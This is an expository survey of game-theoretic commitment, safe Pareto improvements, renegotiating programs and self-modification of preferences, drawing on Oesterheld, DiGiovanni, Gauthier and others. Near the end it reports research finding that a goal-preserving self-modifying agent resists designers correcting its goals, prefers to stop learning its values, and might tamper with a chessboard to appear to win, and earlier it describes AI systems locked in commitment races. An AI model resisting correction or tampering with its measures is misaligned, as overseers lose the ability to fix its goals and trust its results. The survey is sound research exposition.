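With a cap of 1 per round, player 1 can add 1 to player 2's reward for joint B in each of six rounds, until joint B is worth 4 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. If either departs from this plan, the promises stop and both play A. That threat works because one round of promises is too small to stop joint A from being an equilibrium. Player 1 can't get 8.9 in one move, and if it deviates along the way, its payoff returns to about 0.

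Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for any finite game and any equilibrium of it that small changes to the utilities wouldn't eliminate. If the cap is small enough, the players can reach any division of the highest available total that leaves everyone better off than in that equilibrium. If they can destroy utility but not transfer it, they can still reach any outcome that all of them prefer to the equilibrium.

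The condition on the equilibrium matters. In one of their examples, two players get 5 each by default, but player 2 would do equally well by switching. However small the cap, player 1 can use one round of promises to break that tie, then end the promising and force an outcome where player 1 gets at least 9 and player 2 gets only 2.

The theorem shows that good equilibria exist, but not that the players will find one. In the example with A and B, any division of the 7 units that gives both players something is possible, so they still have to settle on a split, and either may be tempted to commit to a demand before the first round. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default rule, such as equal shares of the gain. They also point out that any player can limit the damage by stopping after the first round, when the promises are still small. This is an improvement on unlimited promises, where a single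 announcement can make a player lose almost everything.

### Ruling options out

A party with no money to promise may still be able to give up some of its own options, as a general does by burning a bridge behind the troops. *Bilateral Commitment*, a working paper by Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), studies two players who can each restrict themselves to a range of actions before they play. An equilibrium of the original game always remains possible, because each player can commit to its own part of it. Jackson and Wilkie's promises, by contrast, can eliminate every equilibrium of the original game.

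But players can hardly ever reach a fully efficient outcome in this way. In the example of the two firms that choose prices, the best equal contract has each firm charge 6 and earn 36. Suppose each could instead swear never to charge less than 6. If one firm swears, the other does better to stay free and charge 4.5, which earns it 40.5, so neither wants to be the one that swears. Bade and colleagues prove that, apart from exact coincidences in the payoffs, inefficiency is the rule in two-player games where actions lie on a scale and each player's utility has a single peak.

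Partial gains are easier, since one firm can still act as price leader to the benefit of both. The working paper shows that where such leadership doesn't help both players, restrictions can't either, at least in games where each player benefits when the other takes a higher action and responds by raising its own. Outside that class, it gives an example in which restrictions help both players even though leadership by either one would not. The published version, *Bilateral commitment* (Bade, Haeringer and Renou, 2009), stresses that in some games the players can reach an outcome that both prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

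In this setting, the players can reach the same outcomes in one round as in many, whereas the payment scheme depends on small steps. Restrictions seldom achieve everything a contract could. The reason to prefer them is safety, since they don't by themselves rule out the default. Bade and colleagues suggest tax treaties as an application, since governments often agree on a permitted range of rates and have no higher authority to enforce anything stricter.

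### Racing to commit before knowing more

So far the parties have committed at a fixed time. If they can choose when to commit, each may want to go first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could push advanced AI systems into commitments they haven't thought through.

The argument concerns agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten another if it expects the other to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it worries enough about its reputation. The agent that commits first therefore gets its way. An agent counts as first if it had already bound itself when it learned of the other's commitment, even if the other committed earlier. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself before it learns much about the others.

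In the ten-unit example with fully reliable commitments, a party that sees the other lock in 8 will settle for 2. Suppose it could make itself unable to look, and the other party knew this. Both would then commit without seeing the other's commitment, and each would expect 3.2 in the symmetric equilibrium. The party that chose not to look would gain 1.2, and the other would lose 4.8. If both reason this way, each expects 3.2, less than the 5 each would get if neither could commit.

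*The Commitment Races problem* illustrates the danger with two AI systems that each resolve, early on, to resist and punish bullying. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining solution allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. When they meet years later, they go to war.

Both parties could make reasonable demands and still fail to reach a deal. Suppose ten units are available, party 1 could use all of them, party 2 could use at most 5, and both get nothing without a deal. Nash's solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party two-thirds of the most it could use, or 6.67 for party 1 and 3.33 for party 2. If party 1 has committed to accept no less than 6.67 and party 2 no less than 5, they need 11.67 units, so they can't make a deal and both get nothing. Either rule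 would have given each of them at least 3.33.

Kokotajlo argues that even an agent clever enough to be dangerous could fail to foresee this outcome, because the pressure to commit early stops it from thinking long enough. All the agents would gain if everyone waited and learned more, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. An agent that is good at other problems may also be bad at this one.

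People rarely ruin each other this way, which suggests that the danger is exaggerated, but Kokotajlo gives plausible reasons to treat the human record as weak evidence. He argues that people can't easily bind themselves for life, while a program might do so by changing its code, and that powerful AI systems may have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. These reasons don't show that the danger is serious. In 2019 Kokotajlo was unsure that the problem was a big one, but a year later he added a note ranking it among the most important things to think about.

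In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence) offered a more ambitious reply, arguing that an agent can resist pressure from others by not modelling them until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that a suitable rule can prevent disaster when the two sides' commitments overlap slightly. The retreat seems right, because two agents that both avoid modelling each other are the most likely to make incompatible commitments, even though doing so protects each from pressure.

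The narrower claim is still valuable. The two AI systems are only 1.67 units apart, and if each accepted what the other's rule gives it instead of fighting, they would get 5 and 3.33. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* develops strategies meant to guarantee each party at least its least preferred deal in this way.

The outcome also depends on whether agents give in to whoever commits first. An agent that always yields to early commitments encourages others to make them. If party 2 will refuse any share below 5 however firmly party 1 commits to 8, and party 1 knows this before committing, party 1 gets nothing by demanding 8 and has no reason to rush to commit. But such a refusal is itself a commitment, and it avoids conflict only if the two sides have compatible ideas of a fair share. The people dividing 12 euros shared an idea of fairness, but agents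 with different goals, no common scale of utility and no history together might not.

Another proposal is to add a delay before commitments bind, so that each party can withdraw its own depending on what the others do. Two parties who had both committed to 8 would then find out in time to retreat. But the delay creates a new contest over who withdraws first, so the rules for the delay have to settle that too, and every party has to adopt them before the race begins.

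## Commitments that help however the game would have been played

Parties who foresee a clash of commitments have good reason to sign a contract first only if they agree that it beats what would happen without it. Overconfident drivers in Chicken, for example, turn down the coin toss. If each is 95 percent sure that the other will swerve, each expects 4.3 from Daring. No contract that fixes the outcome or the odds can then satisfy both, because they expect 8.6 in total and their payoffs never add up to more than 6.

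Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, proposed a way round this disagreement. The players change the game so that its outcomes get better while their incentives stay the same, which doesn't require them to agree on an outcome. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves every player at least as well off, and sometimes better off, however they would have played the original game. The players don't need to know how they would have played it, as long as they believe they will play the new game in the corresponding way.

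### Delegates with altered utilities

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries want the same stretch of desert, where geologists have found oil. Each chooses whether to send an army and whether to demand the land or give way. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each does better by sending an army whatever the other does. If both send armies and demand the land, they go to war. Each country's parliament leaves both choices to a commission whose judgement it trusts but can't predict.

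The parliaments can jointly forbid their commissions to raise armies, and reward them as though a clash between two unarmed leaders were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choice as before, with the same rewards, so a commission that would have given way still does. If both would have gone to war, two unarmed leaders now meet in the desert and argue instead. Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion. Programs that read each other could enforce this arrangement as an equilibrium, provided that the default gives each country at least its individually rational payoff.

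Sometimes one player can make the change alone. Suppose two players each send a robot to work on project 1 or project 2. Robot 1 can steal from a shared resource or refrain, and robot 2 can guard the resource or leave it open. Stealing is always better for player 1, so by default robot 1 steals and robot 2 guards. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Robot 1 steals, robot 2 guards | Robot 1 refrains, robot 2 doesn't guard |
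|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Both players gain in every row if robot 1 doesn't steal. But banning stealing alone would also change the contest over projects, because project 1 would then never be worse for player 1 than project 2. Player 2 could end up with 3 from project 1 instead of 4 from project 2. Player 1 therefore bans stealing and also tells the robot to choose between projects as if the payoffs were still 4, 1, 1 and 2. Player 2 then gains 1 in every row.

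Player 1 could instead commit the robot to project 1 and collect 5, like any other leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is often the right way to view such a game. They think the safe version matters when the other side might retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off, as people do when they reject insultingly small offers in bargaining experiments.

### Two assumptions about how people play

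These arguments rest on two assumptions about how the players, or their delegates, behave.

- **Dominance.** Players never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing one from the game doesn't change what they do.
- **Same structure.** Suppose two games have no dominated actions, and one becomes the other when we relabel the actions and rescale each player's utilities. Players then do the corresponding thing in both.

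The dominance assumption is standard, and no Nash equilibrium includes an action that it removes. But it fails if the players can make further commitments, delegate again or play repeatedly. For example, silence is dominated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, yet players with conditional commitments choose it. The assumption therefore requires that nobody makes another commitment after the change to the game, which is a strong requirement when the players are good at making commitments.

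It also doesn't extend to weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In some games, removing these actions in two different orders leaves two different outcomes. Treating both removals as harmless would imply that the players reach no outcome at all.

The same-structure assumption is plausible because rescaling a player's utilities doesn't change that player's choices. A safe improvement therefore has to adjust all of a player's payoffs together, unlike the referee's device, which raised only the payoff from a crash.

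The main objection to this assumption comes from Schelling's focal points, options that stand out for reasons the payoffs don't capture. Two people who have to meet in a city without arranging a place may both go to its most famous station, but they would lose that clue if someone relabelled the options. Oesterheld and Conitzer set such context aside. It could matter in the desert example, since sending an unarmed leader may feel different from sending an army even when the payoffs are the same.

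### Chicken with Concede

Sauerberg and Oesterheld work through a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also Concede.

| Chicken with Concede | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves | Player 2 Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by Swerving than by Conceding, so by default the drivers play ordinary Chicken. But Conceding produces a total of 8, which the drivers could share if they could pay each other.

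They do this through a *token game*. Each driver privately writes "Dare" or "Swerve" on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over together. The words matter only because the drivers have already committed to act in the real game according to what is on the papers.

| Papers of players 1 and 2 | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both Dare with probability 5/12, otherwise both Swerve |
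| Dare, Swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 Concedes and player 1 pays 3 |
| Swerve, Dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 Concedes and player 1 pays 5 |
| Swerve, Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 Concedes and player 1 pays 4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, a gain of (5 − v)/2. No default payoff is above 5, so no outcome leaves a driver worse off, and a driver gains nothing only where their default payoff is exactly 5. Since the new payoffs are a rescaling of the old ones, the drivers have the same reasons to write "Dare" as they had to Dare.

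The two drivers who are each 95 percent sure of themselves would turn down an even split of the 8 units, because each expects 4.3 from the original game. But both prefer the token game, from which they expect 0.5 × 4.3 + 2.5 = 4.65. Both write "Dare" and end up with −2 instead of −9. Drivers who would have randomised still Dare with probability 1/6, and their expected utility rises from 2.67 to 3.83. Unlike the gentlemen's duel, this deal doesn't depend on conflicting beliefs, and it would pass under any beliefs the parties shared.

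The drivers still have to crash five times in twelve when both papers say "Dare", because making that outcome harmless would change their incentives.

### Lotteries, burning, payments and bets

Some token games need no payments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes two countries that dispute a newly ice-free seaway. By default, each claims only the unowned part, either by announcement or with its navy. If both make announcements, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10. Their combined payoff would be higher if both claimed the whole seaway, with one sending its navy and getting 8 and the other making an announcement and getting −1. They avoid this by default because a country that claimed the whole seaway alone would face international outrage.

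If both countries expect about 5, no single agreement can satisfy them, since their payoffs never add up to more than 7. But they can commit to lotteries over the real outcomes that turn each default payoff v into 0.6v + 2. A payoff of 5 stays at 5, while 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

This method doesn't work in ordinary Chicken. If an outcome is Pareto efficient, no player can gain there without another losing, so its payoffs have to stay the same. Each player's new payoffs are a straight-line function of the old ones, so if two different payoffs stay the same, all of them do. Every outcome of Chicken except the crash is efficient, so the drivers can't raise only the crash payoffs. In two-player games, lotteries always allow an improvement if none of the default outcomes is efficient, and they never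 do if two efficient outcomes have different payoffs. If there is exactly one efficient payoff pair, whether they allow an improvement depends on where that pair lies in each player's range of payoffs.

The ability to destroy utility, which economists call burning money, helps in a few more games. In one example, player 1's payoffs can rise only if player 2's stay fixed. To raise an outcome worth 4 and 0 to 5 and 0, the players switch to one worth 5 to each, and player 2 destroys the 5 units, since keeping them would change player 2's incentives. With burning, two players can find an improvement that preserves the game's structure in either of two cases:

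- no default outcome is efficient, or
- there is exactly one efficient payoff pair, it gives some player their best default payoff, and that player could also have got less.

Where lotteries alone fail, burning can benefit only one of the two players.

Payments help far more often, because only an outcome's total payoff then matters. An outcome's payoffs have to stay the same only if their total is the highest in the game. Suppose player 1 in ordinary Chicken got 6 instead of 5 for Daring against a driver who Swerves. That outcome would then have the highest total, 7, so its payoffs couldn't change. Player 1's other payoffs could all move a fifth of the way towards 6, so 1 would become 2 and −9 would become −6. Player 2's payoffs wouldn't change. In general, payments allow such an improvement if no default outcome has the highest total. If some do, payments allow one only if a player gets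 the same payoff in all of them, that payoff is the player's best or worst, and the player has at least one other possible payoff.

In ordinary Chicken, three outcomes share the highest total of 6 but divide it differently, so even payments between the drivers don't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outsider. The drivers commit to both swerving, whatever they write on their papers, and to making payments that reproduce the original payoffs for what they wrote. If both write "Dare", they pay a total of 24 units, which leaves each with −9. Before writing, they sell the outsider the right to this payment. A buyer who expects each to write "Dare" with probability 1/6 should pay up to 24/36, or 2/3 of a unit. If the drivers get this price and split it equally, each one's expected utility rises from 2.67 to 3.

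This scheme fails only if every default outcome has the same total and none of the excluded outcomes has a higher total. But it needs a buyer willing to bet and drivers who can pay 24 units. The drivers must be unable to make other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by committing to Dare. The buyer must have no influence over the game, and the price must stay secret until the game is over, so that neither driver can use it to predict what the other will do. If nobody will put odds on the outcome, two pairs of players with separate games can swap these rights instead of selling them.

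### How often improvements exist

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games at each size from 3 to 9 actions per player, with every payoff drawn at random between 0 and 1. The table gives the percentage of these 350,000 games in which each method offered an improvement. The last column covers games in which both players could gain but preferred different improvements.

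| Method | Any improvement | Both players can gain | Favourites differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| The same, with payments | 10.1 | 10.1 | 5.4 |
| Delegates with altered utilities | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| The same, with payments | 12.1 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Token games with lotteries | 9.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| The same, with burning | 10.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| The same, with payments | 46.3 | 13.3 | 8.4 |

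Token games with payments improve by far the most games, and their mean gain in total utility is about three times that of token games with lotteries alone (0.151 against 0.046, if every remaining outcome is equally likely). But in 71 percent of the games they improve, only one player can gain, so the other has no particular reason to sign. The gainer can't safely buy the other's consent with a fixed fee, because at some outcome the gainer gains nothing and the fee would leave them worse off. If we count only games in which both can gain, token games with payments are barely ahead of delegates with payments.

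The results also depend on how much irrational play one rules out. If players also avoid any action that a random mixture of their other actions strictly dominates, the share of games that token games with lotteries can improve rises from 9.0 to 13.5 percent. Real conflicts aren't random tables, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the percentages.

### What the other side can check

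An improvement is of little use if one party can secretly ignore it. It is hard to prove that a delegate is acting on altered utilities, especially if the decision happens inside someone's head. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* therefore studies promises that anyone can check by watching what the players do, so that courts can enforce them or a breach can damage the offender's reputation.

The simplest such commitment is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Token games also qualify if the players reveal their papers at the same moment and use a public coin toss for any lottery. Since they play the new game themselves, nobody has to inspect a delegate's motives.

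Players can make a more powerful kind of promise if they can prove what they would have done by default, for instance because everyone knows they meant to follow a forthcoming expert recommendation. They can agree to replace each inefficient outcome with a better one and leave the rest alone. In ordinary Chicken, they could replace just the crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such an improvement exists whenever some default outcome is inefficient. But the players must have chosen their defaults without considering the replacement, because otherwise the prospect of a milder crash would embolden them.

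Finding an improvement can be hard even when one exists. For both disarmament and delegates with altered utilities, deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. It is hard because it requires searching a large game for a part with the same structure as the default, much like searching for one network inside another. Even checking a given disarmament is as hard as telling whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. Token games avoid the search because the players build the new game themselves, and standard linear programming quickly finds the best one or how closely the players can approach it.

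These results matter less for small games. In the experiment, an ordinary search found the best altered utilities in an acceptable time for games with up to 9 actions per player. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers a third party who chooses which game others will play. Given an arbitrary list of assumptions, working out which games are safe improvements is again intractable in general, because an improvement has to hold under every pattern of play that fits the list. But for natural assumptions like dominance and same structure, a short set of step-by-step rules is enough to find every improvement that follows from them.

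### Programs that renegotiate

Safe improvements were first developed for players who can't or won't assign probabilities to what will happen. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* whether players who do hold beliefs, possibly mistaken ones, would also choose them. In their model, the players again submit programs that read each other's code.

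Suppose two people have their software arrange a meeting. Slot 1 gives the first person a payoff of 3 and the second 1, slot 2 gives the reverse, and slot 3 gives each 1. If the programs choose different slots, the two people don't meet and both get 0. If each person expects the other's program to yield to a firm demand, each sets their own program to always choose their favourite slot, and they never meet.

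A *renegotiation program* adds a second stage to a default program like these. When it meets another renegotiation program, it

- works out what the two defaults would do against each other,
- proposes a Pareto improvement if the result is inefficient, and
- carries out the proposal if the other program has made the same one, and otherwise sticks to its default.

Here, both programs could propose slot 3 whenever their demands clash. Neither has to soften its opening demand.

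Each player has their own reason to add this stage. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or makes a different proposal, nothing changes. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as before. So adding the stage never lowers a player's expected utility, provided the player is certain the other side won't punish them for it, for example by demanding more from programs that are willing to renegotiate.

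The players still have to propose the same improvement, which can be as hard as choosing a slot. To make a match more likely, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and a fixed rule then picks an efficient one from the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, players always have reason to accept enough outcomes to guarantee each of them a floor, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. For the meeting, each player's floor is 1.

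Suppose the first person adds every outcome that gives the second exactly 1 and the first anything from 1 to 3. None of these is better for the second person than accepting slot 1, so adding them gives the second person no reason to hold out. If the second person does the same in reverse, the two sets overlap at the outcome that gives each person 1. The first person has less reason to add outcomes that give the second 1.5, because the rule might then pick one of them when the second would have accepted slot 1. Each program's set may also depend on the other's, so that an outcome added to help against one opponent does no harm against another.

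The floor is what a player would get by giving in completely, so it varies widely between games. In Chicken it is 1 each, compared with −9 for a crash. Neither driver has agreed to let the other have more than 1, so they would reach the floor by both swerving with probability 5/6 and crashing otherwise. When two parties divide ten units and each may demand everything, the floor is 0, which is also what they would get from a clash. The guarantee therefore prevents only the damage that a conflict does beyond the loss of the prize.

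More rounds of renegotiation don't raise the guarantee. Each player may believe that the other will yield almost everything in the last round, and so offer only tiny steps until then. If both believe this, they finish barely above the floor.

The assumption about punishment is the weakest part of the argument. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni notes that a party might set its demands by a crude test, such as whether the other side renegotiates at all, and ask for more if it does. DiGiovanni also concedes that the published program needs repair, because it offers the floor to any program of its own kind, however aggressive, so an opponent risks little by renegotiating harder. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional will fix this but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

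### Choosing among improvements

A game often has several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. Chicken with Concede has infinitely many. The drivers could add t units to each of player 1's payoffs and 2 − t to each of player 2's, for any t between 0 and 2. Every version is safe, but player 1 wants t to be 2 and player 2 wants it to be 0. If they can't agree on one, they play the original game and may crash.

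Drivers' beliefs can again affect which version they prefer. The two overconfident drivers each expect 5.3 with t at 1 and 4.65 from the version that halves the distance to 5, so they prefer the first. Drivers who expect to randomise expect 3.67 with t at 1 and 3.83 from the halving version, so they prefer the second. All of them gain either way, but a driver's choice reveals something about their expectations, so they have a reason to bluff.

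The choice is still easier than the original one, because the drivers are dividing 2 units that neither would otherwise have. In the random games, delegates with altered utilities almost never led to any real disagreement of this kind, partly because they offered fewer improvements. Payments made disagreements more common and harder to settle, because any gain for one player could then be transferred to the other.

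Oesterheld has raised a more basic difficulty, which DiGiovanni calls the justification gap. A safe improvement is better for a player than the original game, but the player may have a third option that is better than both. In Chicken with Concede, player 1 might do better by committing to Dare than by signing any token game, if player 2 would then give way. So even if everyone would gain relative to the default, some players may not sign. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap by finding changes that improve on every program a player might have used, rather than on one special default.

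### Demands and commitments made beforehand

Parties may still raise their demands because they expect a milder conflict, so each will want some assurance before it takes part. DiGiovanni distinguishes two forms the assurance might take:

- *participation independence*, under which a party demands what it would have demanded if the other side had stayed out of the improvement, and
- *foreknowledge independence*, under which it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would stay out.

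A party could satisfy participation independence without satisfying the stronger condition, foreknowledge independence. For example, it might demand 60 percent of a prize whether or not the other side takes part, but it would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known that no improvement would make a conflict less harmful. Participation independence ensures that joining doesn't worsen the other side's position once the demand is in place. Some researchers want the stronger condition because participation independence doesn't protect anyone from the higher demand itself. Researchers haven't settled which condition parties should insist on, or how to prove that a party meets it.

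The existing proofs also assume that the parties commit at the same time and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. DiGiovanni's unpublished work suggests that the argument still holds without simultaneous commitment, but this needs checking. If the party that commits second has less reason to join, waiting too long could rule out an improvement that both would have accepted earlier.

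Committing too early can also rule out a safe improvement. As in a commitment race, two AI systems might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other's is incompatible, but DiGiovanni points out that a rival that expected this would have reason to demand more. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use safe improvements without prompting. The agenda addresses the risk that earlier systems, or the people in charge of them, could bind their successors to a policy that rules them out.

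## Changing one's own preferences

In the desert example, the parliaments told their commissions to treat a harmless quarrel as if it were as bad as a war. An agent that can rewrite its own goals could change its preferences in a similar way without a delegate. Whether it can benefit, judged by its original goals, depends mainly on whether anyone else reacts to the change.

### Why an agent on its own keeps its goals

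A chess player who stops wanting to win will usually win less often. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued on these grounds that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals, which is known as goal preservation. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent acts at each step and can also replace its decision rule or its utility function. One of their examples is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it swap its utility function for one that gives every situation the top score of 1.

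Whether the program makes the swap depends on how it evaluates the future:

- A *hedonistic* agent values each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
- A *realistic* agent uses its current utility function and takes account of how the change would affect its behaviour.

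Suppose the program wins 60 percent of its games and would win only 5 percent if it stopped caring. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the three agents would value a typical game as follows.

| Agent | Value if it keeps its goal | Value if it makes the swap | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Makes the swap |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.05 | Keeps its goal |

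The ignorant agent sees no difference between modifying itself and not, so it may ruin itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

Self-modification is "harmless" in the sense that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal decision rule, every rule it later adopts chooses as well as the first one would have, by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. To prove this, suppose the current rule is optimal and the agent considers a replacement that would choose worse in some situation that might come up next. Adopting the replacement has a lower expected utility than keeping the current rule, so the agent doesn't adopt it. The same argument applies at each later step. The agent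 may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, as long as it loses nothing by doing so.

Under the theorem, the agent keeps its original utility function whether or not it is a good one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its goals. If its designers want it to learn its values gradually, it will prefer to stop learning. The theorem also does not rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software so that it seems to win.

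When several agents are involved, the most important assumption is that what an agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. A chessboard satisfies this assumption, but an opponent who can read the program's goals violates it. *Closest stable alternative preferences*, a short essay on AI control, calls it "almost a theorem" that expected-utility maximisers are stable under self-modification. Its list of exceptions includes cases where other agents care about the agent's internal structure or put it under social pressure to change. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, studies such choices, where an agent's preferences or intentions themselves affect what others do. An agent that reasons realistically will then sometimes change its goals because doing so serves its current ones, which is also why it otherwise keeps them.

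### Cooperative preferences in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, Sen (1974) described two ways a moral person might rank the outcomes of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone with *assurance* preferences likes joint silence best, but would still rather confess than be the only one to stay silent. Someone with *other-regarding* preferences would rather stay silent whatever the other does. The table gives one prisoner's utilities before and after each change. The new numbers only illustrate Sen's rankings.

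| This prisoner, the other prisoner | Original | Assurance | Other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent, silent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Silent, confesses | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Confesses, silent | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Confesses, confesses | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If both prisoners acquire other-regarding preferences, both stay silent and each gets a utility of 1, measured by their original preferences. But neither has reason to change first. Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, notes that a prisoner who changes alone is open to exploitation, and that if the other has already changed, a prisoner does better by staying the same and exploiting them.

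Assurance preferences are safer. As long as each prisoner can see what the other wants, one who adopts them alone expects the other to confess, confesses too, and gets −1 as before, so the change can't hurt. If both adopt them, mutual silence becomes a Nash equilibrium. These preferences serve the same purpose as the flexible lawyer in the divorce example, but don't require a third party.

In *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations*, Raub (1990) turned this into a game with any number of players. In the *preference adaptation game*, the players first choose the preferences they will act on and then play the underlying game with those preferences. Under fairly general conditions, all of them choosing a generalised form of assurance preferences is an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by choosing differently.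 Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as very early work on program equilibrium, with utility functions as the programming language, and note that Raub assumes everyone knows how the original game would go. This assumption is reasonable in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the desert case.

The weak point is that mutual confession is still one of the new game's two equilibria. Such games are often called stag hunts, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a hunter who has no idea what the other will do may reasonably settle for the hare. With the assurance utilities in the table, a prisoner should stay silent only if they are at least 90 percent sure that the other will. A stronger distaste for betrayal lowers this threshold. If confessing against a silent partner were worth −10 instead of 0, 45 percent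 would be enough. These preferences would serve the prisoners better, though they no longer fit Sen's ranking.

Macintosh sees a circularity here. When the prisoners choose in secret, each wants to stay silent only if the other will, and knowing that they both have this preference doesn't give either a reason to stay silent. The problem disappears if they choose openly, one after the other, because the first can then count on the second to reciprocate.

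Macintosh also objects that assurance preferences lead a prisoner to stay silent even with someone who would have stayed silent anyway, for a payoff of 1 when confessing would have yielded 10. Macintosh therefore recommends preferring to cooperate only with people whose own cooperation depends on it, and to defect against everyone else. These preferences must replace the old ones, because a prisoner who kept both sets would prefer joint silence to betrayal and also betrayal to joint silence. A prisoner who made this change would do better than one with assurance preferences, but an unconditionally silent partner would gain nothing from it.

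### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed that an agent could keep its preferences and change the way it acts on them. A *constrained maximiser* does its part in a fair joint plan if it expects enough others to do theirs that it will benefit. Otherwise it acts like a *straightforward maximiser*, which always does whatever has the highest expected utility at the time.

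If everyone could see which kind of agent everyone else was, constrained maximisers would stay silent with each other and get 1, while straightforward ones would always get −1. Gauthier assumed, more realistically, that people are "translucent", so that others can often tell but sometimes get it wrong. Let

- r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population,
- p be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and
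- q be the probability that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for one of its own kind and suffers for it.

With the prisoners' utilities, the two kinds of agent can then expect

Constrained: −1 + 2rp − 9(1 − r)q

Straightforward: −1 + 11rq

The 2 is the gain from joint silence over joint confession, the 9 is the loss from being the only one silent, and the 11 is the gain from betraying a silent partner. It pays to be constrained if

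p/q > 5.5 + 4.5(1 − r)/r

Successful recognition has to be more than ten times as likely as a harmful mistake if half the population is constrained, and more than 46 times as likely if only one person in ten is. The required ratio is lower when less is at stake in a betrayal. With Macintosh's payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 from best to worst, a ratio above 3 is enough when half the population is constrained.

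Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined this calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation and for limits on the values of the recognition probabilities. Franssen still found the argument defective as an account of strategic choice, since it arguably applies only to one rational actor joining a population of people who follow simple rules. The calculation does treat r as given, which nobody can do if everyone else is also choosing a disposition.

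A more familiar objection is that an agent would do even better by looking constrained and confessing anyway. If an impostor can pass for a constrained maximiser as easily as a real one can, then q equals p, their ratio is 1, and there is never an advantage to being constrained, however many others are. Gauthier's argument therefore depends on signals that are hard to fake. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that evolution can't supply such signals in the form of physical traits that reveal how someone will behave. It also argues that complete transparency is logically inconsistent, but offers a model of partial transparency in which conditional cooperation arises.

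Even an agent who sincerely adopts a disposition to cooperate may change back, because the agent would do better without it once the other prisoner has chosen. If the agent can drop the disposition then, others will foresee this and won't cooperate in the first place. If the agent can't drop it, Macintosh says, the disposition forces the agent to act irrationally. Macintosh therefore prefers a change of preferences, which makes the agent want to cooperate. This dispute over whether the later act is rational matters less for the Pareto test, because two prisoners who visibly and permanently become cooperative each get 1 instead of −1 by their original utilities, whether they changed their dispositions or their preferences.

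### Firms that come to value output

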